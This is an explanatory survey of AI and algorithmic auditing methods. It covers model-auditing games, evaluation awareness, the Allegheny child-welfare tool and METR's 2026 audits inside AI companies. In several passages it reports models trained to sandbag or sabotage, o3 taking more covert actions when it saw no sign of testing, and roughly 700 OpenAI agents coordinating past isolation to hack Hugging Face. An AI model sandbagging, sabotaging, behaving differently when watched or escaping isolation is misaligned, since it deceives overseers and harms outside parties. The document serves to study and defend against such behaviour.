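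White-box tools helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on invented documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty made the agent less successful because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads.

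Even when a white-box tool helped, internal access was not always necessary. In one of the models biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 with each of two tools that need no internal access. The benchmark did not include training-data search, which had helped most clearly in the 2025 game, so its results are not evidence against that method.

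Fine-tuning looked more useful in a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The team misjudged most of the models. Probes gave useful signals but also falsely flagged harmless models that the opposing team had trained to have odd habits, such as using double negatives. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming deliberately, so it is better at measuring what a model can do than at proving that the model underperformed on purpose.

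Automated audits may also record evidence of a problem that their summaries fail to show. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a blind test at Anthropic in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. With the help of an AI agent that tested the models and scored the transcripts, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but those cases were hard to spot among some 2,100 transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This was an easy case because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

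### Planted faults and natural ones

All these games depend on planted behaviours, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small language models harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. How well interpretability tools detected the habits still varied greatly with the training method. Habits were often harder to detect when the researchers had blended them into a model's normal training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise. They were usually much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

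A poorly made test model can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models from that project and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool may therefore do poorly because training damaged the model, or do well because training left an unusually obvious trace.

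*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by studying faults that had arisen on their own. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused the error.

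The researchers collected many such experiments and asked AI agents to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents were given only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in plain language. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models in the main test. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also reports that activation oracles have not clearly improved auditing agents' performance.

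The experiment tested only tools that read activations, because an agent that could steer the model might simply have produced the answer. But an auditor can test whether an edit matters by making it and running the model again, which requires no internal access.

### Models that recognise tests

Running the model again is less informative if the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, argued in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) that outside evaluators need deeper access for this reason. It cited an experiment it had run with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor who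 can only send queries cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
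| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

An auditor who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. But the second row does not prove the opposite, because the model may have recognised a test only after the question suggested it.

Apollo wants evaluators to see a model's raw reasoning and activations, to train it further, and to test versions with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its model to be less aware of being tested during the company's own evaluations, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

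The case for activations depends on whether auditors can interpret them, and Donnelly and colleagues found that auditors cannot yet do so reliably. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in words. They used the sign to label each prompt, then checked whether tools not told about the sign could predict it from the activations before it appeared.

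| Tool | Median AUROC of the best version |
|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.66 |
| Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle | 0.63 |

Random guessing would score 0.50, and on one of the four sets of prompts none of these versions clearly did better. The scores may also be too high, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes and of 22 lens readings after seeing the results. But the sign mostly followed obvious clues such as multiple-choice questions, and the study covered only one model, so the tools might do better elsewhere. The lie-detection probes that Goyal and colleagues tested also did much worse on lies unlike those they were trained on.

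These results make it hard to interpret some of Apollo's other evidence. Apollo reports that Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases for its model Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% in which the model mentioned it. Without a reliable detector, the true figure could be higher or lower. Apollo's advice that evaluators assume test awareness always materially affects black-box test results also goes beyond the evidence. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on the answers of several openly available models.

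The evidence for steering is stronger. One direction that Donnelly and colleagues tried was no better than chance as a detector, with a median AUROC of 0.49. Adding it to the model's activations still raised the share of answers with the section sign from 5.0% to 40.8% on a set of harmful requests. Steering away from test awareness cut the share from 14.8% to 0.9% on ordinary user conversations. An auditor could use the same technique to check whether a model behaves worse when it is less likely to treat a prompt as a test. Telling the model in its instructions that it was not being tested worked at least as well and required no internal access, though it might fail on a model that is more likely to discount such statements.

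The evidence therefore supports some of Apollo's requests more than others. An auditor with limited bargaining power should first ask to edit the model's reasoning, steer the model and train it further, because each produces a change in behaviour that the auditor can measure. Activations are useful for finding leads, provided the auditor confirms each lead with a behavioural test.

Bekavac and Mayer could not tell from X's code how often any mechanism operates or how much it changes what users see, and they recommend combining code audits with tests such as sock-puppet accounts. If those tests find a political skew, the code can help an auditor work out whether it comes from the choice of posts, the ranking weights or the paid checkmark. Neither the code nor the sock-puppet accounts would show whether the skew changes anyone's opinions.

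## Studying the people and organisations around a system

An auditor who has read a CV-screening tool's code and tested its scores may still not know why the vendor designed it that way, or what recruiters do when they disagree with it. Interviews, observation, documents and staff surveys can fill these gaps, but what they reveal depends on where the auditor has access.

| Method | Inside the provider | At the deployer | Outside both |
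|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Engineers and managers, on why they chose a design | Operators and supervisors, on when they follow or overrule the system | Affected people and former staff |
| Observation | Design reviews and launch meetings | Operators making real decisions | Public meetings |
| Documents | Design records, meeting notes and internal test results | Override logs, training manuals and written procedures | Published policies, contracts and replies to public-records requests |
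| Surveys | Staff who build or test the system | Staff who use it | Users, as described earlier |

Former staff can describe a company that refuses to talk to auditors, but their knowledge goes out of date, and some have signed confidentiality agreements or left on bad terms. An agency may take months to answer a public-records request and may black out the parts the auditor most needs.

### Interviews and coding

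The auditor should list the roles that can change an outcome, then interview people in each, including some who like the system and some who avoid it. For the CV tool, these might be the engineers who built the scoring model, the manager who set the pass mark and the recruiters who read the results. Choosing interviewees from a full staff list is safer than letting a manager pick them.

The number of interviews an auditor needs depends on how rare a practice they want to find. If a share p of the staff would describe a practice when asked, the chance of hearing about it from at least one of n randomly chosen people is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 13 interviews, the chance is about 95% for a practice that one in five would describe, but only 49% for one in twenty. Reaching 95% for the rarer practice would take 59 interviews. Many researchers stop when new interviews no longer add new themes, which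 works for common practices but can miss rare ones.

As in surveys of users, questions about a specific recent event, such as "Tell me about the last candidate you interviewed despite a low score", work better than general ones, such as "Do you trust the tool?" Affected people can describe what happened to them, but they have rarely seen the score. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) gathered the views of parents and social workers, some of whom had no experience of such tools. Interviews like these can help an auditor decide what to test, but they can't show how a particular office uses its software.

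To analyse the transcripts, researchers attach a short label, or code, to each relevant passage and then group the codes into themes. If the auditor wants to count something, two people should code the same sample independently and measure their agreement. Suppose they read 100 notes in which recruiters explain why they overruled the CV tool, and mark whether the reason was information the tool lacked. Both say yes to 20 notes and no to 60, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%, but since each says yes to 30 notes, they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

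κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Here 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders should discuss the disputed notes, tighten their definition and code a fresh sample.

Exploratory studies often omit a statistic for agreement between coders because the coders are still developing the categories. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports about children to investigate. Two or three researchers, including at least one who had observed or interviewed the participant, coded each participant's data and settled disagreements among themselves. They grouped 1,529 codes into 380 themes, then grouped those into four over three further steps. They give no agreement statistic, so their study is better evidence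 of what practices exist than of how common each one is.

### Watching people work

Observation can correct what people say in interviews. One Allegheny call screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the allegations in a report did not affect the score, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise.

The researchers watched nine call screeners and two supervisors, asking them to think aloud. They also asked questions as the participants worked, but never during a call, and finished with an interview to check that they had understood. Over about 37.5 hours of visits, the screeners took 32 calls, only seven of which led to a recommendation that used the score, and the supervisors made 14 decisions with it. These are enough cases to learn the routine, but too few to reveal unusual ones.

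People may also follow the rules more closely when someone is watching. To check for this, an auditor with access to the deployer's logs can compare override rates on days with and without an observer. Staff who take part need protection from their managers. The Allegheny researchers described participants only as a group and omitted participants' code numbers from some sensitive quotations.

### Comparing documents

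The auditor should record who wrote each document, when and for whom, arrange the documents by date, then look for contradictions and gaps. At a provider, meeting notes may describe a safer design that the company rejected and left out of its final report. At a deployer, the written procedure may require a review that, judging by the logs, nobody carries out.

Comparing two records of the same case is especially useful. *How to train a bad algorithmic caseworker* (2022) compared scores from a risk assessment tool that more than 30 US states have adopted with the notes of the caseworkers who used it. The scores often did not match what the caseworkers had written about a family's risk. The mismatch alone does not show which record was right, so an auditor would need to follow up some of the cases.

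Interviews can uncover information that is missing from a system's logs. In Allegheny County, supervisors have to write a reason when they overrule the highest scores. Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes followed a score they disagreed with because an analytics team tracked how often they overrode the tool. An auditor who counted every case without an override as agreement would overestimate the staff's confidence in the tool.

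Auditors can in turn use documents to correct what they hear in interviews. Workers believed that adding people to a report raised the score. The technical documentation shows that adding parents or alleged perpetrators does raise it, but adding children lowers it.

### An internal audit in five stages

Auditors inside a provider can use all these methods before release, while the company can still change or cancel the product. Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). It borrows from aerospace, medicine and finance, and tests a product against the company's own stated principles.

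| Stage | What the auditors do | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the product's purpose and the record of similar products | An ethical review and a social impact assessment, with the product team's requirements and principles |
| Mapping | Identify who builds each part, interview them and start listing possible failures | Maps of the people and the system, and a report on the interviews |
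| Artefact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | A checklist, with model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try inputs likely to cause the listed failures | Test results and a chart that ranks risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and recommend changes | A plan for fixes, a file of the design's history and a summary report |

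A model card states a model's intended uses and how well it performs for different groups. A datasheet explains how a dataset's creators collected it. If these documents don't exist, the auditors may write them or require the product team to do so.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented consultancy and two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Mapping shows that the booth might exclude people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, and the datasheet shows that the training photographs include few older faces. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces and turn the automatic trigger off by default. The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child in danger, so the company might cancel the project after the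 audit.

Interviews matter because someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer cases. A test can measure both error rates, but it can't show who chose that balance or why.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. The company also sets the standard for the audit, and the framework does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Because the cases are invented, the paper shows what records a good internal audit should produce, but not whether a company would act on them.

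### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. Its first version used county records to predict whether a child would be the subject of another report, or enter foster care, within two years. It gave each child a score from 1 to 20 and showed staff the highest score among the children in a report. Call screeners recommended whether to investigate, and supervisors decided.

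Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, combined the county's decision records with the same visits and interviews that Kawakami and colleagues describe. They compared the workers' decisions with a policy of investigating every child scoring 15 or more, which is hypothetical because the county has never based decisions on the score alone.

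The first published gaps between Black and white children were 20 percentage points for the score alone and nine for workers using it. County staff then told the researchers that one of the fields identifying children contained errors, and that the county used a different method to exclude cases the tool could not have affected. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran everything on new data from the county:

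| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool, from January 2015 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone, August 2016 to May 2018 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers using the score, same period | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The workers' decisions were therefore much less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been, but about as unequal as their decisions before the tool arrived. Following the score alone would also have meant investigating about 59% of these children, whereas the workers investigated about 47%, so the cut-off could explain part of the difference. In the original data, however, the workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off the researchers tried. A gap in investigation rates does not prove unfair treatment, because one group of children may face more danger.

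The nine call screeners and four supervisors gave several explanations for the difference:

- They considered the whole report. One screener wanted to close a case with the maximum score because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing.
- They thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services and the courts, which is more common among Black families in the county. They discounted scores that seemed to depend on it.
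- Five screeners said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One described a dentist who had not reported the severe neglect of a white boy's teeth.
- They discussed difficult cases with each other, which may have reduced individual biases.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the research group GroupLens, reports that most workers described the reduction in racial disparities as an unintended effect of judging each case as a whole.

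These explanations are plausible but unproven. The interviews took place in 2021, about three years after the decisions, and the county had replaced the first version of the tool in between. The researchers also showed workers the figures before asking what they thought of them, which encourages people to come up with a reason. A stronger test would be to take a random sample of old cases in which workers departed from the score, have coders who don't know the family's race classify the reasons, and check whether those reasons account for the gap.

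The records did not establish whether the score or the workers were more accurate. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. By that measure, the score alone was right 51.0% of the time and the workers 46.5%. In the new data, the workers did better, at 50.4% to the score's 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about accuracy. The interviews also suggest that the measure was wrong for the workers, because they were looking for immediate danger, such as a house without food, rather than predicting foster care two years ahead.

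The county introduced the tool for all its hotline staff at once, so comparing the periods before and after cannot isolate its effect. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, instead compared decisions made with and without access to an algorithm. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. This suggests that a score can make workers' decisions more equal, at least in some settings, even though the Allegheny score alone would have widened the racial gap.

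### The outside critique and the county's position

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) examined the tool's design in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023). At the ACLU's request, the county had supplied the model's weights, internal information about the design, and records used to train the tool.

The critique focused on choices that the developers had treated as technical. One was a threshold for selecting variables, which the developers called "rather arbitrary" in a footnote to their report. Another was to judge a household by its highest-scoring child. If a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 but has siblings who score 10 and 18, the county's rules classify the whole family as high risk, and staff must investigate unless a supervisor overrides the rule. The ACLU calculated that this policy labels 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

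These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they count households instead of children and come from a later version of the tool with a different cut-off. They also describe the labels the tool assigns rather than the decisions workers make. Workers often depart from the score, so the gap in investigations could be smaller, though a label that makes investigation the default is harder to ignore than a numerical score.

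The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none by publication. The county had earlier defended the tool in general terms. In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), it agreed with the ethicists it had consulted that failing to use the most accurate predictor would itself raise ethical problems. The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the tool supports rather than replaces professional judgement, and lists the evaluations the county commissioned. Neither statement addresses the objection to scoring households by their highest-risk child. The defence based on accuracy also depends on a comparison whose result reversed when the researchers corrected their data.

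The Associated Press reported in *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023) that federal civil rights lawyers were looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The county said it had not heard from the Justice Department.

### Auditing police facial recognition from documents

Outsiders with no data from the deployer can still audit its policies. For *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022), Evani Radiya-Dixit of the University of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy assessed three uses of facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, working largely from documents. The audit covered legal standards, technical reliability, human decision-making and oversight. Radiya-Dixit concluded that all three uses fell short of minimum ethical and legal standards.

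Hartmann and colleagues class this as a sociotechnical audit because it considers both the software and the system's effects on the people exposed to it. An audit of documents can establish whether a force has published a legal basis, a bias test or a complaints procedure, but not how often the cameras misidentify people or whether officers follow the published policy.

Missing documents are ambiguous, as missing hiring audits were in New York. A police force that has published no figures on the ethnicity of people it stopped after an alert may not have recorded any, or may have recorded them without releasing them. Both are failures of transparency, but they don't prove that the stops were discriminatory. A public-records request can sometimes show which happened, and an auditor should report "no evidence found" separately from "evidence of failure".

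### Staff surveys

A survey can reach more staff than interviews can, but it is useful only if it includes the right questions. Allegheny County asked workers how confident they were in the tool's ability to assess the risk of a future report or foster care placement. Cheng and colleagues point out that the county did not ask the more basic question of whether such predictions help workers protect children at all.

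In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, using a staff survey as its main evidence. The company surveyed 16 employees because most of its tests of the model's ability to automate research had become too easy to be informative. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

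METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models and has also interviewed Anthropic's staff, criticised the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026):

| Feature of the survey | How it could mislead | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was a chance below 50% | Someone who thought 1% and someone who thought 49% would tick the same box | Significant |
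| Staff had to judge what AI could do in their own field | People may be poor at estimating this | Significant |
| One person never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted a "no" | The summary overstated the agreement | Significant |
| Five people did not initially choose the lowest answer, and Anthropic followed up with them | They might have felt pressure to lower their estimates | Minor |
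| The title named the risk threshold at issue, and a heading mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see" | The wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | A small sample is weaker evidence | Minor |

The small sample is the most obvious flaw, but a larger sample alone would have helped little. If 160 employees had all ticked "below 50%", readers still would not know whether they meant 1% or 49%.

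METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommended using neutral wording, surveying more people, and stating how long each had used the model. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think they had put strong pressure on staff.

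An auditor surveying recruiters about the CV tool could apply the same lessons. Asking "How many of the last ten candidates you rejected had you considered before seeing the score?" is better than asking "Do you use the score appropriately?", and the auditor can check some of the answers against the logs. The survey should be anonymous, and the auditor should count unanswered questions separately. If the auditor follows up on answers that need clarifying, they should also question a random selection of people who gave the convenient answer.

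### How subjective these findings are

Providers can dismiss interviews and observation as opinion. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that sociotechnical evaluations are prone to vague benchmarks. In the police audit, for example, two assessors could read the same documents and disagree over whether a force's oversight is adequate. Auditors can reduce the problem by defining what counts as a pass before they start, scoring the documents independently, and publishing the passage that supports each score.

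Many findings from interviews are factual, however. For example, an auditor can confirm from calendars, emails and other staff whether an analytics team reviews how often supervisors override the score. A single well-documented case also proves that something can happen, even if the auditor interviewed few people.

Statistical results also depend on judgement. In the Allegheny study, decisions about which cases to exclude and how to identify a child helped reverse the result on accuracy, but the finding that workers narrowed the score's racial gap still held.

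The objection is strongest when an auditor uses interviews to measure how common something is or to prove why people acted as they did. Five of the nine call screeners said they allowed for racial bias in reporting, but that does not mean that 56% of hotline staff do so, or that it changed the screeners' decisions. To estimate the share of staff, the auditor needs to survey all of them. To test the effect on decisions, the auditor could give workers matched case files that differ only in the family's race and compare what they decide.

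## Auditing from inside an AI company

In 2026, several leading AI companies let outsiders examine unreleased models, internal records and the work of their staff. METR, the non-profit evaluator that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, took part in three of these engagements. Those three differed greatly in how long METR had, what it could see and how much control the companies kept.

### Three METR engagements

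Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR examined whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them).

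The second engagement followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by a small team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The third engagement, at Anthropic, measured whether AI was speeding up the company's research.

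| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face incident | Research acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Time | Covers 16 February to 16 March | Six days on site | 12 August to 29 October |
| Main evidence | Tests of internal models, and non-public information | Thousands of logs | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Main finding | Agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not a highly robust one | About 700 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, found a way to coordinate | Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

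Six days can be enough to reconstruct an event that left logs, but not to establish how often agents behave this way in general. That would require a sample of ordinary activity as well as the records of a known failure. In July 2026, METR published an outline of the questions investigators should answer in such cases, the access they might need and how to share the findings.

The four companies in the Frontier Risk Report could not veto it, whereas METR's earlier agreements had required company approval for some reports. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could publish. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

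However, any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information. This makes the list of participants hard to interpret. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

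### Measuring research acceleration at Anthropic

In its mixed-method audit of Anthropic, METR used benchmark scores to estimate how fast the models were improving, and company records and interviews to work out why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for just over 11 weeks. METR reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

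METR had less freedom to look around than an employee would. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for those models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

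acceleration = yearly rise since October 2025 / yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025

If the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9. To put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, METR could use the date each became available to most employees. An outsider would see only release dates and miss any model the company never released.

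| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The 95% interval understates the total uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well, and the lowest estimates they produce show hardly any acceleration.

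The estimated acceleration depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. If progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, and the normal rate in the example above was 12 points a year, the same 19 points would mean an acceleration of only about 1.6. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

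METR then looked for causes of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Staff disagreed about the other explanations. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and AI now let them try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

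The 80% is a subjective estimate. If the company was improving its models at twice the old rate and the causes simply add up, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without AI the rate would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the company would not be 12 times faster. If half of a project's time is researchers' work and the other half is waiting for training runs, making the researchers' work 12 times faster would cut the total time to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54% of the original, so the project would go less than twice as fast.

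Most but not all of the METR team agreed with the central conclusion. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks that a benchmark can grade, and METR was unsure how far it extends to other work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite these limits, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

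### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed in the report that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss.

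Readers can therefore examine the benchmark estimate of 1.9 but not much of the evidence behind METR's broader judgement. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious limitation, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

Anthropic also withdrew part of the audit midway, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing capacity between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. The public still has only the company's own account of that division, though the withdrawal is not evidence that the division was bad.

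The access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

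In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor with only the public report could have questioned its wording but would not have known about a higher private figure.

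### What the companies have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge in those words does not specify what access evaluators get, whether they can publish or who pays, so a company could satisfy it with a very limited test.

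Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that the evaluators can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with that team. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require METR to remove certain categories of information.

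Anthropic made a different arrangement with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture, but does not pay METR. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of the terms:

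- Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities.
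- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is unusually clear about redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

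That last restriction weakens interviews as a method. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had ignored a warning, Apollo would need a document, a log or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing the claim. This protects the company from rumours, but it also suppresses true accounts of things that nobody wrote down. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these limited projects fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

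METR has tried to standardise its own terms. After the Frontier Risk Report, it called for clearer rules on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. In October 2026, it published an approach to risk assessment that includes the right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. In the earlier pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI systems, where people can no longer direct or stop them.

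### How much assurance an audit gives

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of audits for the leading AI companies. They define four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can rely on an auditor's conclusion, which deep access alone does not show. At higher levels, auditors take less of the company's evidence on trust. The lowest level, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit with limited access to the system, much like the outside tests that companies already commission. The highest, AAL-4, involves continuous verification that could withstand an attempt to deceive the auditors and would be strong enough to support an international agreement.

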